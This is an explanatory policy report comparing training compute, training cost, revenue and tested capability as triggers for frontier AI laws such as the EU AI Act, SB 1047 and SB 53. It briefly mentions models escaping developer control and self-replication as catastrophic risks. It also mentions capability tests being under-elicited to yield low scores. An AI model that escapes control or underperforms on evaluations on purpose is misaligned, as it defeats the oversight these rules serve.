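# Training computation, training cost or capability: choosing the metric for frontier AI regulatory thresholds

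## What is a threshold in frontier AI law meant to do?

A threshold in frontier AI law determines which AI models or companies have legal duties that the rest of the industry does not. It compares a measured quantity, such as the amount of computation used to train a model, with a set value. Since 2023, lawmakers in the United States and the European Union have tried several quantities, including computation, money, company size and tested ability. None has a fixed relation to danger, because technical progress keeps changing how much ability a given amount of money or computation produces.

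### Frontier models, training and inference

A foundation model is a general-purpose AI model that a developer trains on a broad body of data, usually at great expense, and that people then adapt to many tasks. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which Governor Gavin Newsom commissioned, uses "frontier models" to mean the most capable foundation models at a given time. The set of models that qualify can change within months. *What Are Frontier AI Models?* (Sexton, 2026) listed seven in May 2026, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7, and by December both companies had released stronger models. A statute therefore needs a more stable criterion than "the best at present", preferably one based on something people can count.

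A model consists of a very large set of numbers, called weights, which determine how it turns an input into an output. Training adjusts the weights to improve the outputs. After a long first run, developers usually train the model further by fine-tuning it on narrower data or by reinforcement learning, which rewards it for good results. Inference means running the finished model to produce an answer, sometimes after long intermediate reasoning. The weights do not change during inference.

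Training and running a model both consist of arithmetic, measured in floating-point operations, or FLOPs. A FLOP is roughly one addition or multiplication of two numbers, which Sexton compares to a movement of the beads on an abacus. Training compute is the total number of operations used to train a model, and inference compute is the number used to run it.

A FLOP count is a total number of operations, while FLOP per second is a speed. The two look alike in print and are easy to confuse. Even CSIS, a Washington think tank, makes this mistake in *Toward a Federal Framework*, its comparison of nine sets of frontier AI rules and proposals. A training run of 10^26 operations uses the same compute whether it takes one chip about 3,200 years or 100,000 chips under twelve days, assuming each chip performs 10^15 operations a second.

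### Why lawmakers want a line

These duties take staff and money. CSIS found four of them in every framework it compared: developers must write a safety framework, publish it, assess their models' risks and take steps to reduce those risks. This burden is modest for a company with billions in revenue. It would be much heavier for a university group or a start-up with a small model, and imposing it on them would add little to public safety.

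Bommasani and colleagues see thresholds as a way to keep regulation proportionate, and they cite older laws that use a number to do this. Under the US Fair Labor Standards Act, businesses with less than $500,000 in annual gross revenue fall below the threshold for enterprise coverage and are exempt from certain record-keeping duties. Under the Dodd-Frank Act, the Federal Reserve supervises banks with at least $250 billion in assets more closely. Frontier AI laws try to use a single threshold both to exempt small developers, as the labour law does for small businesses, and to single out a few very large ones, as the banking law does.

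A threshold is also meant to make clear which companies the law covers. Without a clear definition, cautious companies would comply when they had no need to, and others would break the law without knowing it. *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”* adds that the public would also be harmed, through weaker protection and more litigation over who falls within the rules.

Bommasani and colleagues define a threshold as a "simple decision rule" that compares a quantity of interest, such as training compute, with a value, such as 10^26 FLOP. Whoever exceeds the value faces more scrutiny. A law's trigger is the quantity or finding that brings a model or a company under that law.

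### Risk and its stand-ins

Lawmakers want to limit risk. The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a U.S. House of Representatives bill, gives a typical American definition of catastrophic risk: a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The ways a model could contribute include helping with weapons, carrying out cyberattacks without human oversight and escaping its developer's control.

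Nobody can directly measure the risk a frontier AI model poses, especially before the model exists. Legislators therefore choose something measurable and hope that it rises and falls with the risk. *Legal Considerations* describes training compute as a proxy for capability, which is itself a proxy for risk, and warns that rules with nested proxies tend to drift from their original purpose. Either proxy can be inaccurate. Two models trained with the same compute may differ in capability because one developer had better methods, and two equally capable models may differ in risk because one company controls access tightly while another publishes the weights.

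A threshold based on a proxy for risk can be over-inclusive, covering models that pose little risk, or under-inclusive, missing models that pose a serious one. Newsom objected to under-inclusion when he vetoed California's SB 1047 in September 2024, arguing that smaller, specialised models might prove as dangerous as the expensive ones the bill covered, or more so. David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, objected to over-inclusion on November 30, 2026. According to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026), he argued that a proposed federal threshold of 10^25 FLOP is about a hundredth of the computation used to train the leading models and would burden small developers.

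Raising a threshold exempts more harmless models but also misses more dangerous ones, and lowering it does the reverse. Reducing both errors at once requires either a metric that tracks risk more closely or a second condition alongside the first. Anthropic (2026) took the second approach in a June legislative proposal that combines 10^25 FLOP with a minimum level of AI revenue or research spending.

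### The quantities in use

The earliest thresholds, in President Biden's Executive Order 14110 and the EU AI Act, used training compute. SB 1047 and the first version of New York's RAISE Act (New York State Senate) added a condition on training cost. California's SB 53 combines compute with the developer's revenue (Counsel Stack), and the FRONTIER Act adds spending on AI. President Trump's Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), relies on tested ability in cyber operations.

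Three states, California, New York and Illinois, had enacted frontier AI laws by October 2026, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027 (The Paypers, "New York RAISE Act", November 2026). Sponsors introduced the FRONTIER Act on July 23, 2026, and it went to House committees the same day (LegiScan, *FRONTIER Act*, 2026).

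| Instrument | Date | Metric | Value | Status, December 2026 | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US Executive Order 14110 | October 2023 | Training compute | Over 10^26 operations | Rescinded | Bommasani and colleagues |
| EU AI Act | June 2024 | Training compute, plus case-by-case designation | 10^25 FLOP | In force | CSIS |
| California SB 1047 | Vetoed September 2024 | Training compute and training cost | Over 10^26 operations and over $100 million | Never became law | CSIS |
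| New York RAISE Act, first version | June 2025 | Training compute and training cost | Over 10^26 operations and over $100 million | Replaced by the final version | New York State Senate |
| California SB 53 | September 2025 | Training compute, with a revenue tier | Over 10^26 operations; $500 million a year | In force | CSIS |
| New York RAISE Act, final version | Signed December 2025 | Training compute and revenue | As in SB 53 | Takes effect January 2027 | CSIS |
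| US Executive Order 14409 | June 2026 | Tested cyber capability | Set through a classified process | In force; voluntary for developers | Federal Register |
| Anthropic's proposal | June 2026 | Training compute, plus AI revenue or research spending | Over 10^25 FLOP, plus over $500 million or over $1 billion a year | Proposal only | Anthropic |
| FRONTIER Act | July 2026 | Training compute, with tiers for revenue and AI spending | Over 10^26 operations; lower tier over $50 million and at least $1 billion in 36 months | Bill, referred to committees | U.S. House of Representatives |

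Bommasani and colleagues also discuss a model's reach, such as its number of users, as a possible metric. None of the instruments above bases its main threshold on reach, though EU regulators may consider it when they designate a model.

### Six tests for a metric

Six questions help in comparing these quantities. Bommasani and colleagues raise most of them in some form.

1. Does the metric track risk? Their advice is to start from the purpose of the law. If the aim is to protect start-ups, a limit on headcount or revenue may fit. If the aim is to prevent misuse of dangerous abilities, results from tests of those abilities fit better.

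2. Can a developer know its status before training? Companies estimate compute in advance because they have to budget for it. Test results arrive only once a model exists, and user numbers only after release. That can be too late for some duties: a regulator can hardly demand careful handling of training data from a company that discovers after release that the law applies to it.

3. Can an outsider check it? Bommasani and colleagues cite earlier AI policy in New York as a warning that when companies alone decide whether a rule covers them, many may conclude that it does not. Operators of computing facilities may be able to confirm a compute figure, but the public mostly has estimates. Sexton and CSIS both draw on the research group Epoch AI. Sexton gives at least 30 models above 10^25 FLOP by June 2025, whereas CSIS gives about eighteen in May 2026, from a list of the most notable models.

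4. How easily can a developer game it? *Legal Considerations* invokes Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure loses its value once people start aiming at it. A developer could stop a training run just short of a compute line and do the rest later as fine-tuning, which is presumably why SB 53 counts the operations in both. Capability tests have a different weakness. Their results depend on elicitation, the effort that testers put into getting a model's best performance through tools, prompts, extra training or a larger inference budget, and a company that hopes for a low score has little reason to try hard.

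5. What does it cost to apply? Fairly settled methods exist for counting operations. A credible test of whether a model could help someone build a biological weapon takes specialists and time, and the parties first have to agree on which test counts.

6. How long does it last? The number in a statute stays put until a legislature amends it or an agency with the power to do so changes it. Bommasani and colleagues want lawmakers to provide for replacing the metric itself, as well as for updating its value.

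Quantities that a developer knows early, such as budget and compute, describe what went into a model. Evidence that bears more directly on harm, such as tested abilities and actual use, comes later and costs more to collect. A legislature that wants both early notice and a close fit with risk will therefore probably need more than one metric.

### From dollars to capability

The quantities are also connected. A rough chain runs from a developer's budget to what its model can do:

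- training compute = dollars × price-performance
- effective compute = training compute × algorithmic efficiency
- capability depends on effective compute, further training and inference compute

Price-performance is the number of operations a dollar buys. Algorithmic efficiency is how much capability a given amount of training compute yields, relative to a base year. If methods have become twice as efficient since then, a run of 10^26 operations achieves what 2 × 10^26 would have achieved in the base year, so its effective compute is 2 × 10^26 operations. There are no agreed numbers to put into the last line of the chain. That line lists further training separately because an operation spent on reinforcement learning may not add as much capability as one spent in the first run, even where the law counts both toward the same total.

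SB 1047 illustrates the first link. The bill covered a newly trained model only if training took more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million. The two thresholds coincide when a dollar buys 10^18 operations, because $100 million then buys 10^26. According to *Legal Considerations*, any run above 10^26 operations still cost more than $100 million shortly after the veto, so the cost condition would not have excluded any model that met the compute condition. If chips improved until a dollar bought 2 × 10^18 operations, a run just above 10^26 operations would cost about $50 million, and the bill would no longer cover the resulting model, even though the model itself would be the same.

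Company revenue comes before this chain because it indicates what a developer could afford rather than what it built. Risk comes after the chain because it also depends on safeguards, who has access to the model and what they do with it.

Four kinds of change affect the chain at different points. Better algorithms raise algorithmic efficiency, so a developer reaches the same effective compute with fewer operations. Cheaper chips raise price-performance, so the same operations cost less. More inference raises capability at the last step without adding to training compute. A new scarce input changes what the money at the start of the chain buys. If developers have to compete for data or expert labour instead of chips, a bigger budget need not mean more training compute.

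The earlier in the chain a law measures, the more of these changes can alter what the number means. A fixed dollar threshold corresponds to a different level of capability whenever chips, algorithms or inference practices change. Chip prices affect how many developers can reach a fixed compute threshold, but only the later links in the chain affect what reaching it implies about a model. A capability test reflects all four changes, provided that the testers give the model the tools and inference budget its users will have.

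## How do thresholds on training compute work, and does compute track risk?

A threshold on training compute can serve as a definition, as in Executive Order 14110, so that the law covers every model above the number and none below it. It can instead serve as a presumption that a developer may contest, as in the EU AI Act.

### Executive Order 14110

President Biden signed the order on October 30, 2023. Section 4.2 required the Secretary of Commerce to collect information from companies developing or intending to develop "dual-use foundation models", the order's term for general models whose abilities could seriously threaten security (Federal Register, 2023). The legal basis was the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that gives the president powers over industry for national defence.

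Companies had to report their training activities and plans, including how they protected the training process from sophisticated attackers. They also had to report who held the model's weights, how the weights were secured, and the results of red-team tests, which deliberately look for harmful behaviour in areas such as biological weapons, software vulnerabilities and self-replication. The order did not require a licence or directly oblige companies to run these tests. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, argue that the reporting duty still pushed companies to test, since a company with nothing to report would look irresponsible.

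Three thresholds determined who had to report. The main one covered any model trained with more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations. A lower one, 10^23, applied to models trained primarily on biological sequence data, such as DNA or protein sequences. Under the third, anyone with a computing cluster in a single data centre had to report its location and capacity if the cluster had fast internal networking and could in theory perform 10^20 operations per second. At that speed, a run of 10^26 operations takes under twelve days, so the government could learn from these reports where a run above the main threshold was practicable, even if no company had announced one.

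The biological threshold is the hardest of these to justify. Specialised biological tools need roughly a hundredth of the compute of general models, according to Heim and Koessler, so a threshold of 10^26 operations would have missed them. But Heim and Koessler doubt that compute is a good guide to what such tools can do, because data quality matters more for them and there is little research on how their abilities grow with scale. A threshold of 10^23 operations could also cover a great many people, since that much compute costs only about $70,000 at the chip-rental price Heim and Koessler assume.

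All three figures were to apply only until the Secretary of Commerce set technical conditions, which the Secretary would then update regularly. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but California's SB 53, New York's amended RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 all use its main figure, 10^26, in their statutory definitions.

### The EU's presumption

The EU AI Act places extra duties on providers of "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk". A provider is, roughly, the company that develops a model and puts it on the EU market. For these models, it must carry out evaluations, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and maintain security. A model belongs to this class if it has "high-impact capabilities", which the Act defines as "capabilities that match or exceed those recorded in the most advanced models". Article 51 presumes that a model has such capabilities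 once its cumulative training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP.

The legal category is therefore relative to the frontier, while the compute threshold is fixed. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) confirm that the level of capability that counts as "high-impact" is not fixed and that the Commission expects it to change. The guidelines do not bind companies, since only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them.

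A provider has to estimate its compute before the large first training run begins. If the estimate exceeds 10^25 FLOP, the provider has two weeks under Article 52 to notify the Commission. It must give the estimate to two significant digits and explain the method. If the estimate is lower, the provider must keep tracking its total compute, because later training of the same model adds to it.

Along with the notification, the provider may argue that its model is an exception and does not present systemic risks. The provider bears the burden of proof and can submit benchmark results, or forecasts of them if the model does not exist yet, and details of the model's design and data. The European Commission will accept the argument only if it "manifestly" calls the presumption into question, and the provider's duties continue while the Commission decides. A highly capable model that has been made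 safer is still classed as having systemic risk, and its safeguards count only towards the provider's duty to reduce that risk.

In practice, a developer's most promising rebuttal is that its model is much less capable than the best models. This argument should be getting easier to make for models just above the threshold. If David Sacks is right that 10^25 FLOP is about a hundredth of the compute used to train today's leading models, a typical model of that size is probably far from the frontier. Its developer must still notify the Commission, make the case, and meet the obligations until the Commission agrees.

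The Commission can also designate a model below 10^25, on its own initiative or after an alert from the Act's scientific panel, if it finds, based on a list of other criteria, that the model has equivalent capabilities or impact. The provider may ask for a reassessment after six months.

### Why 10^26 in one place and 10^25 in the other

Neither the American threshold of 10^26 operations nor the EU threshold of 10^25 came from a calculation of risk. The difference between them makes most sense as a choice about which models to scrutinize. Heim and Koessler distinguish models beyond the current frontier, which in mid-2024 meant 10^26 to 10^27 operations, from models at the frontier, between 10^25 and 10^26. The American order was aimed at the first group, and as of July 2024 no developer had officially reported a model above its main threshold. The EU threshold already covered existing models.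 Inflection-2 was the only one officially reported above it, but outside estimates also placed others there, including GPT-4 and Gemini Ultra.

A government that wants early warning of something new can reasonably choose the higher threshold, and one that already has doubts about current models can choose the lower. The duties attached to the two thresholds fit less well with Heim and Koessler's suggestion that, other things equal, stricter requirements call for a higher threshold. The US order asked only for reports above 10^26, while the EU Act demands evaluation and risk reduction above 10^25. The right to rebut softens this mismatch, but only for developers who can show that their models lag behind the most advanced ones.

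### Counting the operations

There are two standard ways to estimate training compute. One starts from the model. Text enters a language model as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Processing one token takes about two operations per parameter (the model's adjustable numbers, including its weights), a multiplication and an addition. Working backwards to find out how each parameter should change takes about four more. Hence:

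training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Meta's Llama 3.1 405B has 405 billion parameters, and Meta trained it on about 15.6 trillion tokens:

6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (1.56 × 10^13) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP

This is nearly four times the EU threshold and a little over a third of the American one. EU law therefore presumes that the model poses a systemic risk, while California law does not classify it as a frontier model.

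The formula leaves out some work, notably operations that take more compute when the model processes longer text at once. A fuller count gives 4.06 × 10^25, and the formula's figure is about 6% lower. The fuller count comes from Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025), outside experts whose study for the Joint Research Centre, the Commission's science service, is also titled *Training Compute Thresholds*. For models that use only some of their parameters on each token, the formula should count only the active ones.

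The other method starts from the hardware:

training compute = number of chips × seconds of use × peak operations per second × utilisation

Utilisation is the share of the chips' theoretical peak speed that the run achieves. The European Commission gives the example of a small, unnamed language model whose developer reported 370,000 chip-hours on Nvidia H100s. At a peak of 9.89 × 10^14 operations per second per chip and an assumed utilisation of 50%, training used about 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP.

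Meta used 16,384 H100s to train Llama 3.1 405B. At 40% utilisation, these chips would need about 68 days to perform 3.8 × 10^25 operations, which fits the two to four months that Erben and colleagues give as usual for such runs. They put typical utilisation between 20% and 60%, so an outsider who knew the chips and the 68 days but not the utilisation would estimate between 1.9 × 10^25 and 5.7 × 10^25 operations. That whole range lies above the EU threshold and below the American one. Fairly rough measurement can be enough when thresholds are a factor of ten apart. Accuracy matters more for a run that ends close to a threshold, and here the Commission accepts an error of up to 30%.

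### What goes into the total

Adding up the operations used in training is easier than deciding which ones belong to a given model. Executive Order 14110 did not specify which to count. SB 53 counts the original training run and the developer's later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material modifications, but it has no rule for compute used to generate training data with another model.

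The EU rules are much more detailed. Under the European Commission's guidelines, providers should count all compute that contributes to the model's capabilities, with some exceptions. Erben and colleagues propose a narrower test that counts an operation if it directly updates the final model's parameters or produces training material that depends on that model's current state.

| Computation | European Commission | Erben and colleagues |
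|---|---|---|
| Developer's own fine-tuning and reinforcement learning | Counts | Counts, but items that together make up under 20% of the total need no detailed tracking |
| Generating synthetic data that stays private | Counts, including samples the developer throws away | Does not count if the data could also train other models |
| Generating synthetic data that is publicly accessible | Need not count | Does not count |
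| Training a separate "teacher" model for distillation | Need not count | Does not count |
| Failed experiments and exploratory research | Need not count | Does not count |
| Safety tests and other evaluations | Need not count | Does not count |

The Commission and Erben and colleagues disagree about how to count the compute used to generate synthetic data. If a developer generates 100 answers with a model and trains on the best ten, the Commission wants to count the compute for all 100, because the developer needed them all to find the ten. Erben and colleagues would treat reusable data like a purchased dataset. They argue that an auditor often could not tell which model had produced the data or how many samples the developer had rejected. The Commission's position is closer to the Act, whose recital 111 lists synthetic data generation among the activities to count.

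The choice of which operations to count can change the total enormously. AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's 2017 Go program, learned by playing against itself. Erben and colleagues estimate that it used about 5.4 × 10^13 operations to choose each move and only about 10^11 to learn from it. Counting only the learning step would miss more than 99% of the computation. Both sets of rules would include AlphaGo Zero's self-play, because the games depended on the state of the program at the time. But reinforcement learning for language models increasingly has a similar structure, and a statute that says only "training" leaves unclear whether the computation used to generate data counts.

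In 2024 Heim and Koessler argued that compute thresholds should not count training after the first run. They reasoned that fine-tuning usually took about 1% of the first run's compute, and at most about 14% among the large models they knew of, and that remeasuring compute after every update would be a burden. But DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model released in January 2025, used about 20% of its training budget on later training, according to Erben and colleagues, who include Heim. They concede that they would probably not have expected this a year earlier.

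Another problem arises when one company modifies another's model. Under the European Commission's guidelines, the second company becomes a provider if its modification uses more than a third of the compute used to train the original. For Llama 3.1 405B, that would be about 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP, which is more than the EU's 10^25 FLOP threshold for systemic-risk models. If the company cannot find out or estimate the original figure, and the original is a systemic-risk model, the cutoff is a third of 10^25 FLOP. The Commission admits that few modifications currently reach this level.

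The one-third rule sensibly keeps thousands of small developers who adapt existing models out of the law, but it looks like a weak test of whether the risk has changed. Heim and Koessler cite estimates that improvements after the first training run can add as much capability as a five- to twentyfold increase in training compute. If a modification that uses little compute can do that, the amount of compute it uses is a poor measure of its effect.

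### Checking a declared figure

Compute is easier to verify than capability, but a regulator still depends mostly on what the developer reports. Erben and colleagues recommend that developers report two estimates of compute, one based on the model and one based on the hardware. In 23 cases where both were available, they differed by a factor of about 1.4 on average, so a much larger gap would be a reason to ask questions. The Commission did not adopt this recommendation and lets providers choose a method. Matching estimates would show that a developer's account is consistent, but not that it is true, because the developer could falsify both.

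Independent evidence could come from cloud companies, which know how many chips a customer rented and for how long, and can share this without revealing how the model works. This helps less when the developer owns its data centre or splits a run between several cloud companies. An additional difficulty for Europe is that about three quarters of data centres are outside it. Executive Order 14110 required the Commerce Secretary to propose rules under which American cloud companies would report large training runs by foreign customers, but that requirement ended when the order was revoked.

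To find runs that nobody has declared, regulators could keep a register of large clusters, protect whistleblowers, or look for models that perform suspiciously well for their stated compute. I would put the least weight on the last of these

, because a developer with unusually good methods would look exactly like one that had under-reported.

### The case for compute as a first filter

Heim and Koessler link training compute to risk through a chain of correlations. Research on scaling laws has found that models trained with more compute have lower loss, meaning that they make smaller errors when predicting the next piece of text. Models with lower loss tend to perform better on useful tasks. More capable models can do more damage if misused, and people rely on them more, so their failures do more harm. These correlations are all loose, and Heim and Koessler call compute a "very crude proxy"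 for risk.

Supporters of compute thresholds defend them because training compute is easy to measure and can be estimated before training starts. Compute is also hard to game in one sense. If a developer cuts compute to stay under the threshold without changing its methods, it gets a weaker model, whereas a developer that deliberately fails a capability test keeps a strong one.

They therefore conclude that a crude metric should trigger only cheap or reversible duties, such as notifying the government and testing the model. The test results should then determine which safeguards the developer needs. Regulators in other fields already work this way. The US Environmental Protection Agency first checks whether a contaminant exceeds a set concentration and carries out a fuller risk assessment only if it does. The EU's Digital Services Act uses a threshold of 45 million monthly users to identify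 the platforms that must assess their systemic risks.

### Hooker's objection

The best-known critique of compute thresholds is Sara Hooker's *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, published in July 2024, when she led the research lab of the AI company Cohere. She argued that fixed thresholds are likely to fail because the relationship between compute and risk is "highly uncertain and rapidly changing" (quoted in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, 2026). Smaller models often outperform larger ones, and better data, better training methods and extra computation at inference all add capability that a count of training operations doesn't measure. She also objected that neither the 10^25 nor the 10^26 threshold had a clear scientific justification, and that the laws did not specify how to count operations in newer kinds of model.

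Erben and colleagues defend thresholds, but some of their evidence supports her. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, developers once needed a model with about 34 billion parameters to reach 80% accuracy. Researchers later raised a model with 1.3 billion parameters from 45% to 68% by fine-tuning it on good synthetic data, using about 2% of its original training compute. Such small models still seem less flexible than large ones across different subjects. Compute predicts average performance over many tasks reasonably well but is unreliable for any single task. This matters because laws are usually meant to address particular abilities, such as helping to make a weapon.

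### The replies, and what remains in dispute

In a revised version of their paper, Heim and Koessler replied that Hooker raises relevant challenges but misjudges the purpose of thresholds and misdescribes the laws that use them. A threshold that only decides who gets a closer look can be wrong fairly often without much harm. They also expected that if the link between compute and risk weakened, it would do so gradually, leaving regulators time to adjust.

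This is a good answer to over-inclusion, because the developer of a harmless model above the line does some paperwork and testing and can then, at least in principle, drop the precautions. It does not address under-inclusion, because a dangerous model below the line never reaches the second test. Erben and colleagues reply that the Commission can designate such models individually, which is a fair point about the EU if the Commission learns of the model in time. SB 53 grants no equivalent power, so Hooker's criticism applies more strongly to the American statutes.

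Erben and colleagues largely agree with the criticism that the numbers are arbitrary, and they propose a different purpose for the threshold. They would use compute to pick out the 10 to 20 most advanced models at any time, and they recommended raising the EU threshold to 10^26 operations for that reason. This claim is more modest than the one Hooker attacked, because compute only has to rank models trained at about the same time with broadly similar methods. It also means giving up the idea that models become risky at a fixed number of operations.

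The Commission's guidelines, published after Hooker wrote, address part of her complaint about measurement. They list what to include and require all operations to be counted equally, whatever their numerical precision. They cannot resolve her deeper objection, because even a perfectly measured total may be a poor guide to capability.

The two sides have moved closer on that as well. By 2025 Heim and his co-authors accepted that the correlation between first-run compute and capability had weakened. They also said compute thresholds would become ineffective if companies reused the same base models and made them much more capable through later training that took little compute. They saw no sign of this, and cited the four- to fivefold annual growth in training compute between 2018 and 2024. But that growth shows only that companies kept buying more compute, not how much of the improvement in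 their models came from it. In April 2026, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* still treated falling compute requirements as the most widely discussed structural threat to this kind of regulation.

The remaining disagreement is mostly empirical, about how soon and how often models well below the threshold will be able to do things the law was meant to catch. The EU can respond to such a model without changing its threshold. In California, a model trained with 9 × 10^25 operations falls outside the definition of a frontier model, regardless of how it performs in tests.

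## Why did SB 1047 and the first RAISE Act count training cost, and what became of those tests?

A threshold of 10^26 operations covers every developer who can afford that much computation. In 2024 very few could, but once chips became cheap enough, a start-up might be able to as well. To exempt such companies, California's SB 1047 and the first version of New York's RAISE Act added a minimum training cost in dollars. Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024, and New York repealed its cost tests in March 2026.

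### SB 1047's two conditions

Senator Scott Wiener's SB 1047 passed both houses of the California legislature in late August 2024. Before training a "covered model", a developer would have had to write a safety protocol and make sure it could shut the model down. The developer would also have had to hire an independent auditor every year, and could not have released a model that posed an unreasonable risk of mass casualties or similar harm. These duties went well beyond the transparency rules that California later adopted in SB 53, so it mattered a good deal which developers the bill covered.

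The final text of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) would have covered a newly trained model only if its training used more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million. The developer would calculate that cost using its reasonable assessment of "the average market prices of cloud compute at the start of training".

The dollar figure therefore measured the market value of the computation, regardless of what the developer paid. A company with its own data centre or a large cloud discount would have used the same average prices as any other developer. Because the bill used prices from the start of training, a covered model would have remained covered even if chips later became cheaper.

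A separate test applied to companies that fine-tuned someone else's covered model. Such a company counted as a developer if it used at least 3 × 10^25 operations and the computation cost more than $10 million. At 10^18 operations per dollar, the price at which 10^26 operations cost $100 million, 3 × 10^25 operations cost $30 million. The $10 million floor would therefore have exempted no company that met the computation threshold until a dollar bought three times as many operations.

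Wiener added this floor late, in amendments announced on August 15. The investment firm Andreessen Horowitz had complained in an August 2 letter, *Senate Bill 1047* (2024), that the fine-tuning test had no cost condition. Calvin, writing for one of the bill's sponsors, said in *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview* that the floor would further protect open-source developers and that no agency could change it.

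The amendment seems to have left a gap. SB 1047 also gave the original developer duties concerning "covered model derivatives". These included copies fine-tuned with 3 × 10^25 operations or fewer, but under the final definition only if the fine-tuning had cost more than $10 million. On a literal reading, a copy fine-tuned for $1 million was neither a covered model nor a derivative. Far smaller amounts of training can change how a model behaves. In its June 2024 analysis of the bill, *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection cited OpenAI's statement that behaviour begins to change after 50 to 100 examples. The committee estimated this at roughly 200,000 tokens, compared with a leaked figure of 13 trillion for GPT-4's original training.

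### Protection for start-ups

The $100 million condition replaced a test of capability. The version that the California Senate passed in May 2024 covered any model trained with more than 10^26 operations, as well as any model that developers could reasonably expect to perform as well as a 10^26-operation model from 2024. *Legal Considerations* explains that the capability test kept the bill from covering too few models, because better algorithms would let smaller models reach that level. The cost condition addressed the opposite risk of covering too many, by exempting large models that had become cheap to train.

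Wiener announced the change at a town hall meeting. "We're not looking to cover startups," he said, according to Transformer's *Wiener: SB 1047 is 'not looking to cover startups'*. His open letter of July 1, *Response to inaccurate, inflammatory statements by Y Combinator & a16z* (2024), listed the $100 million requirement among several amendments he had made to avoid covering start-ups by accident.

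According to the California State Senate, Wiener's office estimated that a run of 10^26 operations would cost more than $100 million anyway. But *sb 1047 is weakened*, an essay by a supporter of the original bill, cited a rough calculation by Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark that put the cost at $70 million, or $110 million on older rented chips.

Both estimates are plausible, because the cost depends on how efficiently a developer uses its chips. An Nvidia H100 at 40% utilisation performs about 1.4 × 10^18 operations an hour, so 10^26 operations take about 70 million chip-hours, which cost $140 million at $2 an hour. At 60% utilisation, they take about 47 million chip-hours and cost $94 million. SB 1047 could therefore have covered one developer's model while exempting an identical model from a more efficient rival.

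The essay's main objection was that a model had to meet both the compute and the cost conditions. Once 10^26 operations cost less than $100 million, the dollar figure would become the real threshold, and developers could train ever larger models without reaching it. "Effectively, the 10^26 requirement is dead," the author wrote, but conceded that the practical effect might be small, since the largest models would soon cost far more than $100 million.

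One commenter on the essay went further and defended the change, arguing that if money buys capability at a reasonably steady rate, the first dangerous model will probably be expensive, and the bill would cover it. By the time $100 million was enough to build something equally dangerous, the government would have had time to respond. This defence is reasonable if the law is meant to warn of new dangers, but weaker if it is meant to make every developer of a dangerous model take precautions, because later developers would get the same capability for less money and have no duties.

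Under SB 1047, California's Government Operations Agency would have set the number of operations by regulation from 2027, but only the legislature could have changed the $100 million cost threshold, apart from an annual adjustment for consumer price inflation. The Assembly committee thought the compute threshold might need to change if models trained with 10^26 operations turned out to be harmless or models trained with 10^25 turned out to be dangerous.

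The agency could have exempted harmless large models by raising the compute threshold, but it could have done little about dangerous small ones. At 10^18 operations per dollar, a model trained with 10^25 operations costs $10 million. That is too little to meet the cost condition, so the law would not have covered the model however low the agency set the compute threshold. The committee acknowledged that the legislature might have to change the cost condition if models of 10^26 operations became cheap and dangerous.

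### Objections from opponents

Opponents criticised the dollar floor for contradictory reasons. Andreessen Horowitz called it "largely meaningless" as protection, arguing that even early-stage AI start-ups routinely had training costs above $100 million. It based this on the fact that many had raised well over that amount from investors to pay for training. But SB 1047 counted only the cost of computation for a single model, and training that model also had to take more than 10^26 operations. A start-up could raise $200 million, spend it on staff, data and several smaller models, and never train a covered one.

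In the International Center for Law & Economics' *CA SB 1047 AI bill coalition letter* (2024), a coalition of free-market groups worried that the floor would let too many companies escape regulation. They pointed out that one company might train a model just above the threshold and be "regulated in perpetuity", while a competitor who trained a similar model six months later would have no duties. This is a fair criticism of how the bill would have treated models near the threshold, because a training run that cost $105 million in January might cost $95 million in July with no difference in the risk.

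The coalition also objected that the cost of a training run is not always clear, and that a cost test would give the regulator a reason to investigate companies' finances. The first objection is harder to answer. Using average cloud prices to calculate the cost partly answers the second, because the regulator would need records of chip use more than the company's accounts.

### Newsom's veto

Newsom vetoed the bill on September 29, 2024. His *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024) rejected both cost and computation as ways of choosing which models to regulate. He warned about smaller, specialised models and argued that the bill could give the public "a false sense of security" by concentrating on the largest and most expensive ones. He also complained that it ignored whether people deployed a system in a high-risk setting, let it make critical decisions or gave it sensitive data. The bill would instead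 apply strict standards to "even the most basic functions" if a large system performed them.

Newsom's objection that small models might be dangerous directly challenges both thresholds, although he gave no example of such a model. His objection about how models are used applies better to ordinary harms, such as an unfair loan decision, than to the harms SB 1047 addressed, because a model that can help someone make a biological weapon is dangerous even if most people use it for harmless tasks.

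Newsom agreed with Wiener that California should not wait for a catastrophe before acting, but he wanted rules based on an "empirical trajectory analysis" of AI systems and their capabilities. Exactly a year later he signed SB 53, which kept the threshold of 10^26 operations but not the test of training cost. So he was willing to accept a size threshold in a law with lighter duties, even if he doubted that size was a good guide to danger.

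### The first RAISE Act

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act on June 12, 2025, with a cost test similar to the one Newsom had vetoed. The New York Legislature's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025) defined a "frontier model" as one trained with more than 10^26 operations at a compute cost of more than $100 million, or one produced by knowledge distillation from such a model at a compute cost of more than $5 million.

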